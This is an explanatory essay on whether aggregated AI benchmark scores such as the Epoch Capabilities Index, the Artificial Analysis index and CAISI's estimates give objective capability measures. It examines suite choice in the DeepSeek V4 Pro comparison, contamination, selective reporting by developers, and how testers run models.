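# Whether Aggregating AI Benchmark Results Yields Objective Capability Estimates

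## What a pooled benchmark score is, and what would make it objective

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. It can be as small as forty hard science problems or as large as MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. A pooled benchmark score, or aggregate, is a single number computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. The benchmarks used in an aggregate make up its suite. Companies, journalists and governments use aggregates to rank AI systems, chart the pace of progress, and say how many months one country is behind another in AI.

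*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the European Commission's research centre of about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface to hold a levelling rod at a known height. An AI benchmark is a less settled reference point, because people choose the tasks, the right answers and the metric, and the review concludes that no benchmark is neutral. These choices also have legal weight, because the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

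### Why people pool results

A single benchmark tests only a small part of what a model can do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises the common habit of reporting a high score on a mathematics benchmark as if it established how well a model reasons about mathematics in general. It can also be hard to say what a single benchmark measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where one question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning.

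A benchmark also separates models only over a limited range of ability, because a percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example at each end. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The far later o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. This crowding of the best models near the maximum is called saturation. Epoch AI, the research institute that wrote the paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a chart of scores on any one benchmark over time shows a short climb and then a flat line.

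Another difficulty is that models do not all take the same tests. Pooling handles this by using overlaps in which models took which tests. If models A and B have both taken an easy benchmark, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results link the two benchmarks, and researchers can estimate how A compares with C even though A and C answered no questions in common.

The first attempts to pool benchmark results mostly used averages. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The records cover 4,416 models and 21,176 questions from six benchmarks. The obvious way to rank the models is by their share of correct answers. Jo and Wilson point out that this already relies on a theory, since a plain average treats every question as equally informative about capability.

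Psychologists had analyzed similar tables of scores for a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he inferred a general factor behind them all. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, describes how this idea reached AI research in 2024, when Ilić and Gignac found Spearman's pattern among 591 language models on twelve tests, and Ruan and colleagues reduced a table of scores to a few underlying components. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their tool resembles item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. It produces an estimate of latent capability, an unobserved quantity that the statistical model assigns to each AI model to explain its scores. The aggregates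 now in use include both averages and latent capability estimates.

### Three aggregates in use

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is the continuously updated form of the Rosetta Stone method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index belongs to Epoch alone. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 models with a published value. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, takes results for others from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for the older ones. It then estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using a statistical fit described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The scores are not percentages and have no maximum. Epoch sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines the other scores. Epoch AI puts the GPT-4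 of March 2023 at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. Researchers use the scale mainly to study long trends. Ho and colleagues used it to measure the speed of progress, project that speed forward, and test whether the index would reveal a sudden acceleration.

The **Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index**, published by a company that tests and compares AI models, is a weighted average. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. The company sets these weights by hand. It runs every model through the same suite under the same conditions, so it doesn't have to link results from different suites. The index is mostly text-based and in English. Its readers are largely people choosing a model, and Zhu notes that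 rankings of this kind inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise.

The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also estimates AI capabilities. In its reports on Chinese models, CAISI aims to compare them with "historical frontier AI models from both the U.S. and PRC", as it wrote in its assessment of GLM-5.2. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used an approach based on IRT, which uses results on individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses whole-benchmark averages. It gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. From this result, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek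 V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

These numbers do not always agree. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which covers that report, shows CAISI's chart beside the Artificial Analysis index. The gap between the two countries widens on CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant on the index. This can happen without either publisher making an arithmetic mistake.

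### Three meanings of "objective"

In one sense, a number is objective if it is **reproducible**, meaning that the same data and rule give the same result whoever does the calculation. Aggregates can do well here. Epoch publishes its code, and Artificial Analysis publishes its weights. Zhu froze a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026 under a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can check the analysis against identical inputs. A reproducible value can still change after publication. The ECI fits all models jointly, and Epoch AI warns that new results may slightly shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed. Reproducing an earlier figure therefore requires the data used at the time.

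A stricter requirement is that comparisons between models be **invariant**, meaning that they should not change when someone changes an arbitrary choice. The scores themselves can change harmlessly. If Epoch set its anchors at 0 and 100, every ECI value would change but every comparison between models would stay the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Psychometricians call this ideal "specific objectivity". It requires that a comparison of two test-takers come out the same whichever suitable questions they answered. Truong and Koyejo list it among the attractions of the Rasch model, the simplest member of the IRT family, but it holds when the data fit the model, which isn't guaranteed.

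Ho and colleagues report that their method is not invariant to how benchmarks are divided. If someone splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the fit in effect gives it double weight, even though the questions and answers are unchanged. It can be unclear where one benchmark stops and the next begins. Epoch's current list has separate entries for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and its harder Tier 4, and for two generations of the ARC-AGI puzzles. There are decent reasons for keeping these apart, such as their differing difficulty, but a list that merged them would also be defensible and would weight mathematics and puzzles differently.

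Larger choices can matter more. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction, uses a larger set of benchmarks, drops eight that humans find easy, and adds human baselines. It also scores each "thinking effort" setting of a model separately, whereas Epoch keeps only the best score. Its values differ from Epoch's, even though it pins the scale at 130 and 150 to match. The part of such a difference that comes from benchmark selection is suite dependence, the extent to which an aggregate would change under another reasonable suite.

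The most demanding sense concerns **validity**, the degree to which a number measures what its publisher says it measures. An objective capability estimate in this sense tracks a property of the system that also shows on tasks outside the suite. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence, using the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR publishes for AI models. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of that horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, and checked it on the rest. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), against 0.75 when they used only GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. This is encouraging, though METR's measure is itself a test built for AI models and is far from ordinary work.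 It has also since joined the ECI's suite, so repeating the check on today's index would no longer compare it with an outside measure.

An invented example shows how much the three senses can differ. Suppose a suite has two benchmarks, coding and mathematics, and the aggregate is their plain average. Model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and model B scores 66 and 72, so A leads by one point. Now suppose somebody lists the mathematics benchmark as two, algebra and geometry, and each model scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole. Alternatively, suppose somebody splits the coding benchmark in the same way.

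| What the suite lists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Coding, algebra, geometry | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Two halves of coding, mathematics | 73.3 | 68.0 |

Anyone with the scores and the rule can reproduce each row exactly, but the order of the models depends on how someone drew up the list of benchmarks. Suppose an office also gives both models 100 jobs unlike anything in the suite, and A finishes 30 and B finishes 45, because A's developer had trained it on questions very similar to those in the coding benchmark. The original average then also ranks the models wrongly for work outside the suite. The middle row ranks them correctly, but only by luck, because nobody split the mathematics benchmark with office jobs in mind.

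### Three views of what the number is

How much such failures matter depends on what one takes an aggregate to be.

On a realist view, a pooled score estimates a general capability that AI systems actually have in varying degrees. Truong and Koyejo build on the work of psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who argues that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Epoch AI leans toward realism when it compares the ECI to an IQ test and describes its target as "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". The best argument for realism is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Among the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

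A common cause would produce that pattern, but so would a network of abilities that support one another directly, with no general capability behind them. Truong and Koyejo describe such network models and concede that it is often impossible to tell the two accounts apart from data. In Zhu's analysis, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which would happen if a single capability were growing or if developers were improving many separate skills in parallel.

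Others treat an aggregate as a useful summary whose weights express a purpose. The UN Development Programme has long experience with composite indices of countries, and its *Pointing the way* describes them as "guiding tools rather than precise measurements". Artificial Analysis likewise calls its index "a helpful synthesis". It gives half the weight to knowledge work and coding, which makes sense for a business customer, while a security-minded agency has reason to give cyber skills a fifth, as CAISI does. On this view, aggregates with different weights serve different purposes, so it is not a problem if they disagree. But this position may be too comfortable, because a claim of usefulness can't be tested until the purpose is specified. Artificial Analysis, for example, is confident that its index is a more useful synthesis than any other metric, without saying what it is more useful for.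 The purpose is also the first thing people leave out when they quote the number, as when a headline says "eight months behind" without mentioning the five domains and their equal weights.

The sceptics hold that no single number can be meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no scale for AI on which one more unit always means the same amount of "how much better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "how much hotter". Someone who scores six out of ten in mathematics is not 50% better at it than someone who scores four, and the spacing of ECI values comes from modelling assumptions. Epoch maintains that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but this follows from its assumption that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped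 curve. A differently shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them.

The objection therefore weakens claims about how far apart models are, or how fast they are improving, more than claims about which model is ahead. Rankings have a separate problem, because the order can reverse from one domain to another. Some researchers would rather publish a profile of each model. The *ADELE technical blog*, for example, profiles 15 language models on 18 capabilities each. Jo and Wilson, who are not full sceptics, think no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, and ask evaluators to state which one they have assumed.

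Ho and colleagues, who built the ECI's method, are not pure realists either. They say that their statistical model assumes a single number can cleanly capture capability, "which is of course not the case", and a plain-language account by Epoch AI calls the assumption "over-simplified". They kept it because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks and they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predicted scores matched the actual ones with an average R² of 0.71. These were largely the same scores used to fit the model, so the R² shows how well a single number can summarize the existing results but is little evidence about other tasks. The errors also had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted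 on GeoBench, which involves images and on which Google's Gemini models did better.

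## Choosing the benchmarks

There are far more AI benchmarks than any aggregate can include, and the choice of which to leave out can change the result a great deal. In the spring of 2026, people who looked at different benchmarks came to different conclusions about DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run it.

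### Two, four or eight months behind

DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese rivals. According to *Model Drop* by handyai, V4 Pro scored 93.5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the highest in the comparison, and 89.8% on the mathematics benchmark IMOAnswerBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 75.3%. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, such as V4 Pro's 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

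CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's data that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* quotes DeepSeek's own, more modest estimate that it trailed the best models by three to six months.

On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI found a similar lag when it fitted trend lines to the best American and the best Chinese models, using results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is for how far open models in general trail the frontier, so it can't settle how far behind one particular release is.

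The disagreement between two months and eight seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reported 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%, but CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. V4 Pro fell much further behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges; PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

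CAISI's published scores, in per cent, make it possible to check how much depends on those three.

| Benchmark | Domain | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 91 | 90 | −1 |
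| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94 | 96 | +2 |

The averages below are simple arithmetic on these scores. CAISI did not publish these averages or use them to reach its eight-month figure, which comes from a statistical model of individual tasks.

| Suite and weighting (arithmetic) | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
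|---|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks, plain average | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| All nine, with the five domains weighted equally | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, plain average | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| The same six benchmarks, with their three domains weighted equally | 84.7 | 84.1 |

Opus 4.6 leads by almost eight points when the domains count equally. V4 Pro leads by less than one point when the three benchmarks are removed, but that lead depends on half of the remaining tests being in mathematics. If the three remaining domains count equally, Opus 4.6 is ahead again.

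The order is unlikely to reverse by accident. Dropping any one or two of the nine benchmarks leaves Opus 4.6 ahead on a plain average. Of the 84 ways to drop three, only this one puts V4 Pro ahead.

The arithmetic shows that the comparison depends on these three benchmarks. It doesn't show which suite is right, because that depends on whether the three are good measures of what the aggregate is for. Removing them leaves no tests of abstract reasoning or cyber skills, so the shorter suite measures something narrower, though that may be enough for some purposes.

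### Which domains, and how difficult

A suite that covers many domains better supports a claim about general capability. But nobody can run every test, so covering more domains usually means fewer tests in each. CAISI's table has three mathematics benchmarks but only one for cyber and one for abstract reasoning. When the domains count equally, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight and PortBench gets a tenth, so the three disputed benchmarks make up half of the average. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks, so a fifth of the weight in the model's domain-weighted average comes from an incomplete run of one test.

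A similar dispute arose in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 and published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested cyber skills, biology, chemistry or the handling of long documents. The 35 scores therefore gave little indication of how dangerous K3 might be. CAISI assessed the model's cyber skills separately with ExploitBench, which records how far a model gets in developing a working attack. K3 scored 32% and did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

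The aggregates also gave different results for K3. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an unofficial estimate of its ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, partly because it relies less on hand-set weights. That is an advantage, but Epoch still chooses which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues write that, for the pool they used, Epoch prioritizes benchmarks that capture economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are already widely used. Benchmarks that Epoch runs itself must also be easy to run. These rules are sensible, but they can conflict, since an economically valuable task may be slow and expensive to test.

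The choice of domains can also affect which skills developers improve. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse benchmarking as a game between a designer, who publishes a score, and a developer, who then spends effort where it raises that score most cheaply. In the simplest case, with one test item and one way to improve on it, the best weight is

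$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

where w is the value to society of doing better on the item, x is how readily effort improves the result, s is the amount of noise in the result, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Without noise the weight is just w. As the noise grows the weight shrinks, because a cautious developer needs a larger reward before it will invest in something that may not show up in the score.

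Haupt and colleagues then compared the items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks, with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. None of its three mathematics benchmarks was among the best choices for serving the workers' preferences. This counts against a suite full of mathematics if the purpose is to encourage AI that workers want, but much less if it is to predict who will produce the next scientific result. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits consumers, scientific users and safety.

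Difficulty matters too, and some of the tests in CAISI's table are close to saturation. Scores on PUMaC 2024 range only from 93% for the small model GPT-5.4 mini to 96% for GPT-5.5, although CAISI's overall estimates place those two models very far apart. On each of the six benchmarks that favour V4 Pro in the recalculation, the highest and lowest scores are at most ten points apart. The gaps on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are 39, 37 and 33 points. These three benchmarks decide the comparison and also separate the models best, which is a decent argument for keeping them. The argument isn't conclusive, because a test can separate models sharply on a skill that few people need.

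Ho and colleagues found that few models had good scores on the newest very hard benchmarks, which made the estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty highly uncertain and probably too high. A suite designed to last therefore needs some tests that are moderately hard for today's models and others that they mostly fail. If it is also meant to describe older models, it needs some easy tests.

### Public or private tasks

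Anyone can download a public benchmark, check it for mistakes and rerun it. Public benchmarks also have many users, which produces the overlapping results that an aggregate like the ECI needs. But developers can see the questions too, and may train a model on them, either deliberately or by accident because the questions and answers are in the web text used for training. Researchers call both cases contamination. A developer can also train a model on very similar questions without using the real ones.

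*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, while machine-learning researchers routinely published it online. Public benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to the book, which treats the deep-learning advances of the 2010s as a triumph for them. That record is a good reason not to dismiss a result merely because the test was public. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can be trained on a test along with the rest of the web.

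Private tasks make memorisation much harder, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them because they can't check whether the instructions are clear, the answer key is correct or the tasks happen to suit one company's models. CAISI counts ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench as held out from developers, but the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is only "semi-private", because a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI built PortBench itself, and when it released the V4 Pro results it had published only a short description of the benchmark, with a fuller one planned.

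Contamination is one possible explanation for V4 Pro's software engineering scores. The model scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified but 44% on the private PortBench, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 79% to 60%. However, GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same drop as V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder in a way that larger or stronger models handle better. Or DeepSeek and OpenAI may both have prepared their models for tests like SWE-bench Verified. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and the kind of work they require, as well as in whether developers could see them.

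### Who chooses, and whether they have seen the results

The main criticism of CAISI's suite is that CAISI itself developed two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6. On a charitable reading, DeepSeek had tuned its model for familiar tests, so it did worse on new ones. A less charitable reading is that an American agency tested a Chinese model on tasks the agency had made, then announced that American models were well ahead. CAISI isn't disinterested. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. DeepSeek also had an interest in how its model looked.

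CAISI addressed part of this in the evaluation itself, writing that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and had not selected benchmarks based on results. Suppose two models are equally good, and each leads on ten of twenty benchmarks. A developer that looks at the results first can publish the ten its model won, whereas it could expect to win about five if it had to name ten beforehand. Every published score could be accurate in both cases, but only the list chosen in advance would give a fair impression.

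Pre-commitment prevents evaluators from choosing tests after seeing the scores, but it doesn't prevent bias in the original choice. An evaluator who already knows that a group of models is strong in mathematics and weak in cyber can commit in advance to a suite with many cyber tests. CAISI had evaluated earlier DeepSeek models, so it had some idea of their strengths. Its report includes no date or public record of the commitment, so readers have to take its word. Publishing the list of tests and their weights before the model's release would be a stronger procedure.

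The suite had also changed since CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Only four of the eight benchmarks in that evaluation's capability table reappear in the V4 Pro table. CAISI had good reasons to replace some of the others. On MMLU-Pro, for example, all seven models in the earlier table scored between 85.5% and 90.2%, so the benchmark hardly separated them. Still, an evaluator who commits to a suite for only one evaluation can choose different benchmarks for the next. Keeping the suite fixed would avoid that problem, but the tests would saturate. Artificial Analysis faces the same trade-off when it revises its index.

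CAISI's table allows a rough check on whether its tests were unfair to V4 Pro, a Chinese model. If they were, V4 Pro should do worse on them than an American model that matches it elsewhere. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, is a reasonable comparison because CAISI's overall estimates for the two are close. V4 Pro scores three points higher on average on the six benchmarks other than the disputed three, and 1.5 points higher on the two that CAISI built, where both models do badly. This makes it less likely that the tasks were chosen to disadvantage Chinese models, though the suite could still favour the largest and most expensive models from any country.

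Developers can also select among models, by submitting many unreleased versions to a leaderboard and publishing only the one that does best. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, calculates that this adds about 11 points on its rating scale after 50 such tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena was defending its own leaderboard when it gave this figure, but it is plausible that a lucky early score fades as new users vote. On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, a lucky score stays unless somebody adds new questions.

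### Which benchmarks developers highlight

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Only a few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025.

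*Benchmark Health Index (2026)* provides similar evidence from a different kind of document, the official technical report. It collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the reports for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026.

The study shows that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because most of the benchmarks in them do not appear in a rival's announcement. It cannot establish that developers hide bad results. Baack and colleagues looked at blog posts and press releases but left out model cards and technical papers, where a developer may report a less flattering score. They also could not see tests that a company ran but never published. Some of the variety in benchmarks exists because their data include models that generate images, audio or video, which are not tested on subjects such as olympiad mathematics.

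Baack and colleagues also found that developers' announcements attributed different skills to the same benchmark, depending on the story the developers wanted to tell. The researchers therefore sorted the benchmarks by what their original creators said they measured. Among the 15 most popular benchmarks, mathematics accounted for 41.7% of the highlights. Many tests presented as measures of knowledge or reasoning in general consisted mostly of science and mathematics. One researcher did the sorting alone and the others then reviewed it, so a different team would probably get slightly different percentages.

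Developers influence how benchmarks are created as well as how they are used. In the same data, 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Industry involvement makes it harder for anyone building an aggregate to find tests that AI companies had no part in designing. It isn't necessarily a bad sign, because companies have the money and the access to models that good tests require.

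This affects even aggregates that do not take their scores from announcements. A rule that favours widely used benchmarks will tend to favour the ones that developers promote. Ho and colleagues examined 41 benchmarks and found that at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on 26 of them. The pool from which Epoch draws therefore depends partly on what developers chose to highlight.

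### How much the choice affects long-term trends

A small change in the suite can matter when comparing two models released within a few months of each other, as in the V4 Pro case, but results over longer periods are more stable. Ho and colleagues removed a random fraction of their benchmarks, re-estimated every model's capability from the rest, and calculated how fast the best models had improved. Across 100 random selections, the median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. On the paper's original scale, which uses these units, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so a year of progress is about the difference between those two models.

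This is good evidence that no handful of benchmarks produces the trend by itself. At the low end of the range, the best models would still have improved at nearly four-fifths of the estimated rate. However, the test concerns growth across many models and several years, so it doesn't show that two models ranked next to each other would keep their order.

Random removal also can't show how benchmarks that were never in the pool would change the results. Suppose 30 of 40 benchmarks test mathematics and coding. A random half will contain about 15 of those, so nearly every smaller suite will have the same slant as the full one. If AI models have improved more slowly at managing a long project with vague instructions, for example, and no benchmark in the pool tests that, then all 100 selections will miss the slower progress and still give similar results. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks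 probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and fall far short of covering economically useful work. A more demanding test would add benchmarks from outside the pool, ideally from people who had not seen how the existing models perform.

Random selections also differ from those an interested party would make. In CAISI's table, 83 of the 84 ways to drop three benchmarks leave Opus 4.6 ahead, so someone who tried a few at random would probably conclude that the order was secure, but a company that wanted V4 Pro to win would choose the one exception.

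Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion more directly. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of the eight developers had publicly reported its own model's result on it. From benchmarks dated 2024 or later, they chose the 9 optimized-for and 10 other benchmarks with results for the most models. The date limit was intended to make the two groups similarly difficult. They then estimated the models' capabilities from each group separately. To make the two sets of estimates comparable, they included one benchmark in both groups to fix the scale, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

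Models looked better on the optimized-for group by an average of 0.12 units, as would be expected if developers had trained heavily for the tests they report, or reported only the tests that suited them. To find out whether this could be chance, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random into two equal groups, 100 times for each reference benchmark, and measured the difference each time. The p-value, which is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the reference benchmark. The difference was therefore not statistically significant by the usual threshold of 0.05.

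The test found no clear sign of gaming, but it was not very sensitive. It used only 19 benchmarks, and its definition of "optimized-for" is crude, because a company can report a score on a benchmark it never trained for, or train on tasks similar to a benchmark it never reports. Both errors make the two groups more alike and a real effect harder to find. Averaging over all models can also hide a large effect at one company, such as the one people suspected at DeepSeek.

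The difference of 0.12 units may be due to chance, but at 0.55 units a year it works out to about 2.6 months of progress (Ho and colleagues put it at a sixth of a year). That hardly matters on a chart covering several years, but it would matter a good deal in an argument over whether a model is two, four or eight months behind.

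## Collecting comparable scores

Once a publisher has chosen its benchmarks, it needs a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, from which it calculates the aggregate. Each score depends on which version of the model the tester used, how they ran the test and whether the answer key was right. Most cells are empty. The 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues collected fill about a fifth of their table. The scores in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the independent reconstruction of the ECI, fill only 6% of its table.

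### Which version of a model counts

Two models can share a name. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October. Ho and colleagues estimated their capabilities at 1.81 and 1.97, a gap equal to about three and a half months of progress at the rate they estimated. Epoch treats versions released on different days as separate models.

Many recent models have several "thinking effort" settings, which control how much they reason before answering. Epoch AI used to give these settings separate values, and one of its tables lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with an ECI of 141.96. Mordi reports in *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method* that the index has since switched to each model's strongest results, because models tested in many configurations were being counted several times. Epoch's current documentation confirms that the index uses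 the highest score a model achieved on each benchmark under any setting or hosting provider.

The rule suits an index meant to show the upper end of what a model can do. But a model's best coding score may come from one setting and its best mathematics score from another, so its row can combine scores that no single setting produces. The rule also favours models with more attempts. Suppose a model would score 70% on average in each of five settings, and each measured score has a random error of about three points. The best of the five will average about 73.5%, while an equally good model tested in only one setting will average 70%. Epoch AI can reduce this effect on the benchmarks it runs itself by repeating them. For example, it runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

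The rule change also affected one of the two models that fix the ECI's scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, but 150 now corresponds to GPT-5's best results. If high effort had been much better, every other model's score would have dropped relative to GPT-5's, even though those models performed no worse. This probably didn't happen, because Aigazine's *GPT-5 Benchmark Error* reports that Epoch found a bug that had been running GPT-5's high setting as medium, and the two settings still had the same ECI after the correction.

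Evaluators must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Developers of closed models often put filters around them to block dangerous requests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the capability scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from versions with these filters switched off. With the filters on, a model blocked from writing an exploit would look unable to write one. CAISI did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse, so its scores may still understate what some models could do.

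These scores help judge how dangerous a system might be if somebody bypassed its filters. They are less useful to a customer, who gets the filtered version. The distinction matters less for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it decides which filters to add.

Even an open-weight model can come in more than one form. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed version that stores its parameters less precisely, because that seems to be the version its developer, Z.ai, offers to users. To check that neither the compression nor its own setup had hurt the model's performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmark AIME 2026.

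### How the tester runs the model

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that the many choices involved in running a benchmark make any two scores hard to compare. According to The Decoder's coverage of the article, one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and use different "temperature" settings, which control how random the model's answers are.

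The differences can be larger on long tasks. For these, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and controls how it works through the task. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone can move a score by up to 11 percentage points. That is more than twice the five-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's results on the same benchmark.

The tester also has to decide when to stop a model's attempt at a task. CAISI sets a limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Each token the model writes counts in full, while those it reads count for much less. The limit is 500,000 weighted tokens per task in SWE-bench Verified and a million per task in PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. A model that reaches the limit before finding the answer gets the same score whether or not it would have found it with a higher limit.

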